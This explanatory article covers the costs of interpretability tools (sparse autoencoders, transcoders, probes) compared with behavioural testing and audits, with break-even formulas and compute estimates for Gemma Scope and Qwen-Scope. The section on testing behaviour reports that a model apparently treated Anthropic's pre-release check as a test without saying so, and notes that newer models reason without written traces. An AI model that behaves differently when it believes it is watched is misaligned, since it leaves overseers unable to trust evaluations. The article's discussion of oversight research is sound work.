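# Interpretability as a fixed cost or a cost per model: what it means for AI developers, open-weight models and regulation

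## Interpretability, evaluation and audit: the basic terms

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity, not just its outputs. Most of the research concerns large language models, such as Claude, Gemini and Qwen, which produce text piece by piece. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. An automated training process sets these numbers, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, compared this to growing a plant, because the developer chooses the conditions but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models that would have a good chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive.

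Researchers have built tools that do part of that job. Building and using them both take computing power and skilled people. Whether the tools can make safety checking cheap depends a good deal on how often their makers have to rebuild them. If a tool works on every later model, its makers can spread the cost of building it across all of those models, which they can't do if each new model needs its own version.

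### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The numbers the model computes internally while processing an input are called its activations. It computes new activations for each input, while its parameters stay the same. Activations contain the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but a person can't read that information directly from the numbers.

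Researchers initially hoped that each neuron, a single computing unit inside a layer, would represent one concept. They did find some neurons like that in image models, including one that responded to cars. But in language models, Amodei writes, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores concepts in an overlapping way because it has more concepts than neurons. Any single text, though, involves only a few of those concepts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a set of interpretability tools, gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity when asked about Einstein and the concept of eggs when the subject is omelettes, but probably doesn't use relativity for omelettes.

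The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, relies on this. It is a small network trained to reproduce a model's activations as closely as possible using entries from a large learned dictionary, with only a few active at once. Each entry, called a latent, is a fixed list of numbers that the SAE can add in at a greater or lesser strength.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations are only four numbers long, and an SAE for it has 64 latents. The model reads "What is the capital of France?" and at the last token its activations are (3.1, 2.0, 5.9, 1.0). The SAE sets 61 latents to zero and uses three:

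| Latent | Usually active on | Strength | Its fixed numbers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 12 | text about France | 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 3, 0) |
| No. 35 | capital cities | 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 0) |
| No. 58 | questions | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Sum | | | | (3, 2, 6, 1) |

The four opaque numbers can now be read as "France, strongly; capital cities; a question, weakly". The sum differs from the original by 0.1 in two places, and anyone who reads only the latents misses any information in that difference. Real SAEs are much larger. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which makes the Qwen models, describes SAEs for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token. Each dictionary has sixteen times as many latents, 50 or 100 of which are active at a time, and each of the model's 36 layers has its own dictionary.

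Researchers add the labels in the second column of the table after training. Training an SAE doesn't specify which concepts it should find, so researchers collect passages on which a latent is active and look for a pattern, or ask another language model to. Google DeepMind's team did this with a latent that was active on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "socks" in "knock their socks off", and concluded that it had to do with idioms. This conclusion is reasonable but remains a guess. Latents often match a recognisable concept, but some don't.

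Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active latents, but it imitates a layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input, rather than reproducing the activations it receives. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the training objective adds the difference between the transcoder's output and the layer's real output to a penalty on how active the latents are. Because the latents stand for steps in a computation, researchers can use them to trace a path through the model. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

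While both tools describe whatever turns up, a probe detects one chosen property. It is a simple classifier trained on activations, and someone has to supply labelled examples of the property first. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages over the tokens and compares the score with a threshold. The model has already computed the activations in order to answer, so the probe adds only its own small calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The paper also reports that existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

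Researchers disagree about whether the trained dictionaries are needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons directly. He calls this a working hypothesis. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give it some support in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Across 13 published transcoders, latents that closely track a single neuron made up roughly half of the active latents in the later layers. Many of the other latents were unstable. When they retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 latents from a different random start, only about 9,800 latents had a close match in the other version, and some 7,600 of those were neuron-like. So a researcher's label for a latent in one dictionary may not fit any latent in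 another, even when both dictionaries were trained on the same model.

Neurons also have weaknesses. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried 1,500 two-word phrases and found transcoder latents that picked out the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while single neurons almost never did. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without training or labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If that is good enough for a given purpose, there is no need to train a dictionary, and the only expense is reading the neurons.

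### Testing behaviour, and auditing

Most safety tests today are behavioural evaluations, which examine a model's outputs and actions rather than its internal workings. Testers set the model exam questions, try to talk it into giving dangerous instructions, or put it to work in a simulated office and watch what it does. The same questions will run on almost any model, whatever its internal structure. These tests also measure conduct, which is what people ultimately care about. By contrast, an active latent labelled "deception" might mean that a model is lying to its user, or that it is helping with a novel about a con man.

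Tests of a model's behaviour can miss what it conceals. Amodei likens testing for deceit through conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but nobody would rely on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a milder case from Anthropic's checks on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers had trained one copy of the model to turn activations into plain text and another to turn the text back into activations. Some of the text indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention one. If a model handles tests differently from real work, its test scores are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. The training method rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly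 require the text to be true, so the researchers corroborated these cases by independent methods.

Testers have some reason to expect the problem to grow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability researchers worry about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

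An audit is an assessment of a model or a developer by a party outside the company. It may include behavioural evaluation, interpretability, both or neither. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the most advanced developers to verify the company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. That takes in board minutes, staff interviews, records of computing use and protection against theft of the model, because harm can arise even from a model that never reaches the public. No tool for reading activations could settle whether a company guards its parameters properly. (Anthropic's researchers also call their check of Claude Opus 4.6 an audit, but there the company was examining its own model.)

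How much of a model an outsider can examine depends on their access. With what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, an auditor can send prompts and read replies. White-box access covers everything, including the parameters and the training data. For most leading commercial models, only the company can grant white-box access. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can also record its activations, though the training data may still be secret. Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal for closed models and consider only part of it relevant to open ones.

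People who download a model can also make derivatives of it, and the original developer may never learn of them. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), merging (combining the parameters of several models), pruning (removing parameters) or quantising (storing parameters less precisely).

### Five levels at which a cost can fall

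A factory that makes plastic parts pays $10,000 for a mould and $1 per part for plastic and machine time. The mould is a fixed cost because the factory pays for it once, however many parts it makes, while the $1 is a cost per part. The average cost is the total divided by the number of parts. It is $10,001 for a single part, $101 each for a hundred and $2 each for ten thousand, and it never falls below $1. If the customer changes the design, the factory has to recut some or all of the mould, so the cost of the mould is fixed only for one design.

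For AI safety, the thing to count is models examined. A fixed cost is one that somebody pays once, however many models are then examined, and a per-model cost is one that somebody pays again for every model. Real costs are spread more finely than that, over at least five levels:

| Level | When the cost returns | A familiar activity |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Never | Inventing the SAE |
| Model family | With each new generation of models | Setting up the software and settings that train SAEs for that generation |
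| Model | With each model | Training the SAEs, layer by layer |
| Derivative | With each altered copy | Checking whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals |
| Query | With each prompt | Running a probe on what a user has typed |

A model family means the models of one generation from one developer that share architecture and training data. Developers tend to publish tools under a family's name, which makes it easy to count too many costs at the family level. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models from two generations with one training procedure, but each SAE fits one layer of one model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* likewise describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of each of the ten models in the Gemma 3 family. The procedure is a family-level cost, but the training runs are model-level costs, and their total grows with each model added to the family.

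Those ten Gemma models are five sizes in two versions, one straight from initial training and one that Google fine-tuned to hold conversations. For each conversational model, which is a derivative of the original, Google DeepMind's team fine-tuned the original's SAEs. Each derivative therefore added a cost, though the team didn't have to train new SAEs from scratch. Outside developers who fine-tune an open-weight model can likewise fine-tune the existing SAE or train a new one. They can also use the old SAE unchanged, though it may no longer fit.

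One activity can also have costs at several levels. The whole field shares the idea of a probe, but a probe for Gemini is trained on Gemini's activations, so training it is a model-level cost. Running it adds a small cost to every prompt. Audits are even harder to assign to one level. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews whenever a company releases something new, continuous automated monitoring between releases, and periodic deep assessments of slower-moving matters such as governance. The governance assessments are a company-level cost that recurs on a schedule, however many models the company releases.

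"Fixed" and "per-model" are therefore the two ends of a scale. Costs at the fixed end, like that of inventing the SAE, are incurred once, however many models appear. Costs at the per-model end recur in full for every model, including every derivative. Family-level costs lie in between, since they are fixed for someone who examines the ten Gemma 3 models but recur for someone who has to keep up with each new generation of Gemma. Query costs depend on use, so they are higher for a popular model than for an obscure one, even if neither model changes.

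Suppose most of the cost of looking inside models is paid once for the whole field or once for each model family. A developer that had already paid for its newest family would save little by skipping the check on one more model. One set of tools might work on the many derivatives that other people make from an open-weight model, even when those people couldn't afford to build the tools themselves. A regulator might be able to require an internal inspection of every release without shutting out small companies. If most of the cost instead recurs for each model and each derivative, all three outcomes seem much less likely.

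## When a fixed cost beats a cost paid for every model

An expensive interpretability tool can still be the cheapest way to check models if its owner uses it on enough of them. The number needed depends on four quantities. F is the cost of training the tool for the first model. The repeat share, r, is the fraction of F that the owner must pay again to fit the tool to each later model. Reading one model with the finished tool costs m, which covers computing and researchers' time. Checking one model by a rival method, such as a behavioural evaluation by an outside firm, costs b, which the developer pays in full every time.

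### The break-even point

With the tool, the first model costs F + m to examine and each later one costs rF + m. For N models the total is

F + (N − 1)rF + Nm

while the rival method costs Nb. Setting the two equal and gathering the terms in N gives F(1 − r) = N(b − m − rF), so the methods cost the same when the number of models is

N* = F(1 − r) / (b − m − rF)

The denominator is the saving on each extra model, which is the rival's price minus the costs of reading and of refitting the tool. The numerator is the expense those savings have to recover. It is F(1 − r) rather than F because rF is already subtracted in the denominator for every model, including the first. If the denominator is zero or negative, there are no savings, and the tool never breaks even however many models its owner examines.

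As an invented example, let F be 1,000, m be 20 and b be 100, all in thousands of dollars. If the tool fits every later model without further training, r is 0 and each model saves 80. Dividing 1,000 by 80 gives 12.5, so the tool is cheaper from the 13th model on. If r is 0.05, refitting costs 50 for each model after the first, which cuts the saving on those models to 30, and the tool is cheaper only from the 32nd model on. If r is 0.1, refitting costs 100, so each model after the first costs 120 including the reading. That is 20 more than the rival's 100, so the tool never becomes cheaper.

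| Models examined | Tool, r = 0 | Tool, r = 0.05 | Tool, r = 0.1 | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,650 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 1,260 | 1,860 | 2,460 | 1,300 |
| 32 | 1,640 | 3,190 | 4,740 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 7,950 | 12,900 | 10,000 |

The repeat share matters more here than the size of F. With r at 0, a tool with ten times the fixed cost still breaks even at 125 models, a number that someone who checks thousands of derivatives would easily reach. But with F at 1,000 and r at 0.08, the tool never breaks even, because r has to stay below (b − m)/F. F still matters whenever r is above zero, because the recurring cost is rF. With r at 0.1, for example, halving F to 500 would let the tool break even at 15 models. A tool that needs complete retraining for every model (r = 1) is worth having only if F is below 80, in which case it's cheaper from the first model.

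Software companies have long faced a similar choice. A company with many similar products can copy and adapt an old one each time, or build a common platform and derive each product from it. For *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse*, Krüger and Berger (2020) interviewed staff at Axis Communications, which makes network cameras, and reviewed 57 publications about reuse elsewhere. In nine studies that gave figures, deriving a product from a platform saved a median of about 67%. In five, writing a feature so that other products could reuse it cost about 20% more than writing it for a single product. They conclude that a platform pays off only if developers reuse its features several times, and warn that the savings vary widely between organisations.

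A saving of 67% still leaves a third of the cost to pay with each new product, even in an industry where engineers deliberately design the parts to fit. Nobody designs a new language model's activations to fit a dictionary built for an earlier model. The analogy is loose because the third isn't strictly a repeat share, but it gives a reason not to assume that r is close to zero.

The rival method may also get cheaper with repetition. Copying and adapting an old product is already cheaper than starting afresh, by 35% according to one report that Krüger and Berger cite. An evaluator who reuses the questions and software from the last job could make a similar saving. Suppose b is 100 for the first model and 65 for each one after it. A tool with r at 0 then becomes cheaper from the 22nd model instead of the 13th. With r at 0.05 it never becomes cheaper, because refitting and reading together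 cost 70 per model.

### Tools that go out of date

N is also limited to the number of models the owner examines per month multiplied by the number of months the tool stays useful. In the invented example with r at 0, a developer that releases one model a month needs the tool to last 13 months to break even. If the tool is obsolete after six months, the developer has spent 1,120 on six models that the rival method would have covered for 600. Someone who examines ten models a month with the same tool would get through 60 in that time, for 2,200 instead of 6,000. Even a tool that fitted all ten models of the Gemma 3 family perfectly would not break even at these prices unless its owner also used it on derivatives.

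A tool can go out of date because the models change or because someone invents a better tool. In the first case the owner can refit it, and r covers the expense. But r may rise the longer the owner waits between refits. An engineer at Axis told Krüger and Berger that if you leave a copied system alone for a year and a half, the Linux kernel and other components will have changed and the copy may stop working. Interpretability tools could well behave the same way, with a small r for someone who refits them at every release and an r close to 1 for someone who skips three generations.

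When a better method appears, the original F is lost, whatever the value of r. Varian observes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, a survey of the economics of technology markets, that personal computers and operating systems become technologically obsolete long before they stop working. Trained dictionaries could become obsolete in the same way. If Cammarata is right that people can understand most neurons directly, a laboratory with a large collection of SAEs may no longer need them, even though they still work.

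### Costs that grow with the model

So far the formula has used the same F for every model, large or small. But larger models have more and longer activations, and training on them takes longer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training times for 30 SAEs on each of three models, using the same two graphics processors and about 500 million tokens per SAE. Training all 30 took roughly 17 hours for Gemma-2-2B and 60 hours for Gemma-2-9B (the names give the approximate number of parameters in billions). So a model about four and a half times as large took about three and a half times as long. Size isn't the only influence, since Qwen-2.5-3B took 37 hours, more than double the time for Gemma-2-2B, although it isn't much bigger.

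If F rises with model size, refitting can become expensive even when the repeat share is small. In the invented example with r at 0.05, suppose that each model is 10% larger than the one before and that refitting costs rise in proportion. Refitting then costs 55 for the second model and a little over 80 for the sixth, which uses up the whole saving. The tool would have been cheaper from the 32nd model if F had stayed constant, but now it never becomes cheaper. This assumes that b and m stay constant, but larger models also cost more to test behaviourally. If all the costs grow at the same rate, the tool still breaks even, so the result depends on which cost grows fastest.

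At the extreme, the cost of the tools is proportional to the cost of the model. Suppose that every model needs its own tools, and that training them always costs 2% of what it cost to train the model. The developer then pays 2% on each release, and examining more models doesn't lower the average. The developer may be able to afford this, but it isn't a fixed cost, even if it is paid only once per model and before anyone uses the tools.

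Researchers can try to avoid refitting by training one dictionary on several models together. *SPARC* (2025) describes one such method, which encodes the activations of all M models for each batch of data, then reconstructs every model's activations from every model's latents. That takes M² decoding passes, or four for two models and a hundred for ten. An earlier method, the universal sparse autoencoder, picks one model at random for each batch and reconstructs all M models' activations from that model's latents, which takes only M passes. According to *SPARC*, the difference matters little in practice, because training the dictionary takes much less time than running the data through the models to collect their activations. But researchers have to collect activations from every model, so the time this takes also grows with M.

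Joint training therefore spreads the work across models without turning it into a fixed cost. It might save more work in reading the latents, since a researcher could label each one once and use that label for every model in the set. That would lower m in the formula, not F.

### Cost per fault found

The break-even calculation assumes that both methods give the same results. If one finds more faults, a fairer measure is the cost per fault, which is the average cost per model divided by the average number of faults found per model. Over many models, the tool's average cost per model approaches rF + m, so its cost per fault approaches (rF + m)/d, compared with b/e for the rival, where d and e are the average numbers of faults that the tool and the rival find per model.

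This can reverse the earlier answers. With r at 0.05, the tool in the invented example ends up costing 70 per model against 100. If it finds three faults in every ten models while the rival finds six, each fault costs 233 with the tool and 167 with the rival. With r at 0.1 the tool costs 120 per model and never breaks even. If it finds nine faults in ten models, however, each costs 133, and the tool that lost on price is the better buy. (False alarms count too, since someone has to investigate them, and that time belongs in m or b.)

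*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a small real example, using SAEs for a model that predicts protein structure. The researchers used a language model to judge which latents had a recognisable meaning. Judging all 141 latents in their panel cost $28.76. Judging only the stable ones, meaning those that also turned up in independently trained dictionaries, cost $2.94, about a tenth as much. The cheaper search also found fewer meaningful latents, about nine against 17 if one divides the totals by the reported cost per find, so the cost per find fell only fivefold, from $1.69 to $0.33. The same accounting applies to a search for faults in a model.

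The stability filter also has a fixed cost, because it requires training extra dictionaries. Two more training runs would probably cost more than the $28.76 it takes to judge the whole panel, so the filter isn't worth it at that scale. For a full dictionary of 2,048 latents, it would cost roughly $420 to judge them all and $43 to judge only the stable ones, so the extra training could be worthwhile. But a simpler filter that needs only one dictionary might make that training unnecessary. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that keeping only the latents that track particular residues, the building blocks of proteins, would leave 25 to judge and yield 14 finds.

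### Replacing other tests or joining them

These calculations assume that the tool replaces the rival method. If developers use it alongside their existing tests, the total cost for N models becomes F + (N − 1)rF + N(m + b), which is more than Nb for any number of models, so the tool never breaks even. It may still be worth the money, but only if it finds faults that the other tests would have missed.

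The tool might replace only part of the existing testing. If it replaces a share s, the saving per model is sb − m − rF. With the invented figures and r at 0, a tool that replaces half of the testing is cheaper overall from the 34th model onward. One that replaces a fifth saves only as much per model as it costs to read, so it never recovers its training cost.

Medicine offers some evidence on which outcome to expect. Cutler and Huckman (2003), in *Technological development and medical productivity*, studied the spread of angioplasty in New York state between 1982 and 2000. In angioplasty, a doctor opens a blocked heart artery with a balloon on a thin tube. It is cheaper than bypass surgery and much easier on the patient, but total spending still rose. Many of the people who had angioplasty weren't candidates for surgery and would otherwise have received only medical treatment. Over two decades,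 using angioplasty in place of surgery offset only 10 to 20% of the increase in spending. Cutler and Huckman also cite an earlier study of diagnostic tests, which are closer to model checks than operations are. It found that new tests tended to be added to older ones instead of replacing them.

That isn't necessarily a waste. Cutler and Huckman judged that the extra angioplasties improved health by enough to justify their cost. Replacement also became more common in the later 1990s, once doctors had more practice and small coils called stents kept the arteries open. Something similar could happen with models. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 to have ten releases evaluated, and a tool then appears that can read a model for 20. If the developer switches to the tool and also reads 90 previously unchecked derivatives, reading all 100 models costs 2,000. That is twice the original bill, before adding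 F, but it covers ten times as many models.

When a tool is added to existing tests, the average cost per fault is misleading. Baker (1999) illustrates this with a well-known example from health economics, a proposal to screen for bowel cancer with six stool tests in a row. The first test found 66 cancers at $1,175 each. By the sixth, almost no cancers were left to find, and the cost per additional cancer was $47 million. His figures add up to an average of about $2,400 per cancer for all six tests, which sounds reasonable but hides that the last few were nearly useless.

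The value of an interpretability tool depends on how many faults it finds that the behavioural tests missed. The sixth stool test added so little because it repeated the previous five. A tool that reads activations draws on different evidence, so it might add more, as it did in Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.6. But if it mostly finds problems that testers would have noticed anyway, it will add little, as the sixth test did.

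### Few suppliers, or a shared one

High fixed costs also affect who does the checking. In the invented example with r at 0, one organisation that examines 100 models spends 3,000, or 30 per model. If two organisations examine 50 each, each pays the 1,000 for training, and the average rises to 40. With ten organisations examining ten each, the average is 120, which is more than the rival method costs. The largest supplier can always undercut the others because it spreads the training cost over the most models.

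Economists call an industry like this a natural monopoly. Varian writes that large fixed costs with small or zero marginal costs (the cost of one more unit) are very common in information goods, and also occur in computer chips, where a factory costs billions and one more chip costs a few dollars. Price competition doesn't easily fix this, because if rivals drove the price of a reading down to the 20 it costs, none would recover the 1,000. *Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods*, a theoretical study of markets in which products differ in quality, likewise concludes that competition leaves one firm behaving almost like a monopolist, even when anyone is free to enter.

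Varian is less gloomy about the consequences. Firms compete hard to become the largest, which can keep prices low, and in a fast-growing market the leader can lose its place quickly, as WordStar and WordPerfect did in word processing. The advantage of size also shrinks as more of the work has to be repeated for each model. With the repeat share r at 0.05, one supplier of 100 readings spends 79.5 per model, and two suppliers splitting the market spend 89 per model. Splitting the market therefore adds about 12% to the cost, compared with a third when r is 0.

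Instead of relying on a dominant supplier, a government, a group of developers or a charity could pay F once and share the result. Google DeepMind and the Qwen Team already publish tools for their own open-weight models. For anyone who downloads a tool that fits, F is zero, so the tool is worth using if m is less than b. But everyone who relies on the same dictionary also misses the same things, a drawback the formula doesn't include.

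Sharing helps more when the models are alike. Varian recounts how small American carmakers pushed for standard parts in the early twentieth century because they couldn't otherwise reach the scale to compete with Ford and General Motors. The two large companies showed no interest until the late 1920s. Small AI developers might have a similar reason to build on a common open-weight model, since a tool already trained for that model would need less refitting for each of theirs.

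## What it costs to train interpretability tools for one model

In the break-even formula, F is the cost of training a tool for the first model. Developers of SAEs have published enough detail to estimate the computing part of F, though they rarely give a dollar figure. For a model of 9 billion parameters, the computing could cost from about $2,000 to more than $100,000, depending mostly on how many SAEs someone trains.

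### How an SAE learns

To train an SAE, researchers run the model on billions of tokens of text and record its activations at one chosen point. They either save the activations to disk or stream them straight into the SAE. Training adjusts the SAE's parameters batch by batch until the SAE can reconstruct the activations well, and it leaves the model being studied unchanged.

Google DeepMind writes the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its 2024 suite for the Gemma 2 models, as two equations:

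f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of n activations for one token. The encoder multiplies x by W_enc, a table with one row for each of the M latents, and adds the offsets b_enc. This gives every latent a provisional strength. The function σ then sets most of the strengths to zero. In Gemma Scope, σ zeroes any strength below its latent's own learned threshold, while in *Qwen-Scope* it keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's column of fixed numbers in W_dec and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂.

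The training process tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by λ. In the earlier example about the capital of France, three latents rebuilt the activations with an error of 0.1 in two places, so the squared errors add up to 0.02. If λ is 0.05, the three latents add 0.15, and the loss is 0.17. A fourth latent that removed the error completely would lower the first term by 0.02 but raise the second by 0.05, so training would discourage its use. With a lower λ, the SAE would use more latents and make smaller errors, but people would have more latents to read.

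### The compute for one SAE

Nearly all of an SAE's parameters are in its two tables, so it has about 2nM of them. A common rule of thumb is that training a neural network takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to calculate the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For T tokens, then, the compute (the total number of operations) is about

6 × 2nM × T = 12nMT

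One of the larger SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for every layer of Gemma 2 9B has 131,072 latents and takes activations of 3,584 numbers, for a total of about 940 million parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Google DeepMind reports that eight TPUv3 chips could process a batch for an SAE of this size in 45 milliseconds. At 4,096 tokens per batch, the whole run would take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

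Training an SAE also requires running the model to get its activations. That takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so putting 8 billion tokens through 9 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, three times as many as training the SAE. (An SAE for an early layer needs less, because the later layers don't have to run.) Running the model therefore takes most of the compute for a single SAE, but only a small share if someone trains hundreds of SAEs on the same activations.

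### From one SAE to more than 2,000

Each SAE covers one site (a place within a layer where researchers record activations) in one layer, at one dictionary size and one level of sparsity. Gemma Scope has three sites per layer: the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP step, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity. Google DeepMind trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

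The release lists the layers, sites, dictionary sizes and token counts, so anyone can apply the formula to it. The table gives the result for only one sparsity level per combination.

| Part of Gemma Scope | Latents per SAE | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers and sites | 16,000 and 65,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 9B, all layers and sites | 16,000 and 131,000 | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
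| Three layers of each of these models | 1 million | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Everything else | various | 0.9 × 10²¹ |
| Total | | 12.0 × 10²¹ |

The third row covers only six SAEs but accounts for 30% of the total, because they have very large dictionaries and were each trained on 16 billion tokens. Since 2,000 SAEs is about five times 400, the full release should have taken around 6 × 10²² operations.

Google DeepMind published the total in two forms. Its announcement gives the total as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate distillation labels (outputs from a larger model that the smaller one learns to imitate). The technical paper gives it as more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The same rule of thumb lets us compare the two. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion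 tokens, which takes 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and learned from about 8 trillion tokens, which takes 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². The two results agree closely with each other, and fairly well with the estimate from the table.

At the speed of the 45-millisecond example, 6.4 × 10²² operations would take about 277,000 TPUv3 chip-hours. Newer chips are much faster. A GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 44,000 hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $130,000. Rents vary a good deal, and the total changes in proportion. A single SAE of the kind described above would take 31 GPU-hours and cost a little under $100, excluding the cost of running the model.

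### Storage, staff and failed runs

The $130,000 does not include storage. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 115 terabytes. Google DeepMind calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, though the figures depend on the infrastructure.

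Researchers who rent storage might find it cheaper to rerun the model than to keep its activations. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, those 115 terabytes cost $2,300 a month, while running the model over the same tokens again takes about 100 GPU-hours, or $300. Storing the full 20 pebibytes would cost $450,000 a month, more than three times the bill for training. Streaming the activations avoids the storage bill, but researchers then have to decide in advance which SAEs they want, and run the model again if they later want a different dictionary size. Google DeepMind chose storage partly because it let the team retrain SAEs whenever it liked.

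Staff may well cost more than either. The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors, and the team had to build shared servers because training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the chips busy. If the project took three person-years at $300,000 each (both figures are invented), salaries came to $900,000, about seven times the estimate for computing. Much of this work doesn't have to be repeated, however. The Gemma Scope 2 team adapted the training software from the first suite.

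Developers also train SAEs that they never release. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic first trained many SAEs with different dictionary sizes and training lengths to find the best use of a given amount of compute, then tried several learning rates (how far the parameters move at each step) for the large runs. Even in a successful run, many latents can be wasted. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but 65% of them were "dead", meaning that they weren't active on any of 10 million sample tokens, which left about 12 million live ones.

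Such waste depends partly on technique. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They had changed the SAE's initialization and added a term to the loss that reactivates dead latents. Their SAE was less than half the size of Anthropic's but had more live latents, about 15 million. Improvements like these lower F for anyone who later trains an SAE.

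### The suites of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make the tools, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, as in most of the first suite's SAEs, the formula gives about 5 × 10²² operations, or 33,000 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because the token count is an assumption and the formula overstates the computation for some of the tools.

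*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides twelve SAEs for every layer of every model, covering three sites, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, as well as eight transcoders per layer. Training a transcoder takes about as much compute as training an SAE of the same size, because it has the same two tables and only the target differs.

The formula fails for tools that span several layers. A cross-layer transcoder reads activations at one layer and predicts what that layer and all later ones will compute, so each latent needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it can write to. A model with 10 layers has 55 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a model with 20 has 210. Doubling the number of layers therefore nearly quadruples the parameters, and also the arithmetic if the computer performs every multiplication, including those by zero.

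Most of that arithmetic is multiplication by zero, because only a few latents are active at a time. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip the zeros. If 100 latents are active and each writes to at most 20 layers, the decoder adds up at most 2,000 contributions, however large the dictionary is. If the number of active latents stays fixed, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. But the computer still has to store all the parameters, which grow with the square of the number of layers, so the team split them across many chips.

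The team also saved time by assembling each multi-layer tool from finished single-layer ones. It picked latents from each layer in order, skipping any that closely resembled one already picked from an earlier layer, and then trained the combination further. Even so, only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have cross-layer transcoders. For the larger models, the multi-layer tools cover only four layers.

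*Qwen-Scope* is a leaner suite, with SAEs only at the residual stream. The Qwen Team released them in 14 groups, two for each model. Multiplying out the published dimensions gives the following sizes:

| Model | Layers | Parameters per SAE | SAEs | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 134 million | 56 | 7.5 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 537 million | 72 | 38.7 billion |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 134 million | 48 | 6.4 billion |
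| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 537 million | 64 | 34.4 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 839 million | 128 | 107.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 134 or 537 million | 96 | 32.2 billion |
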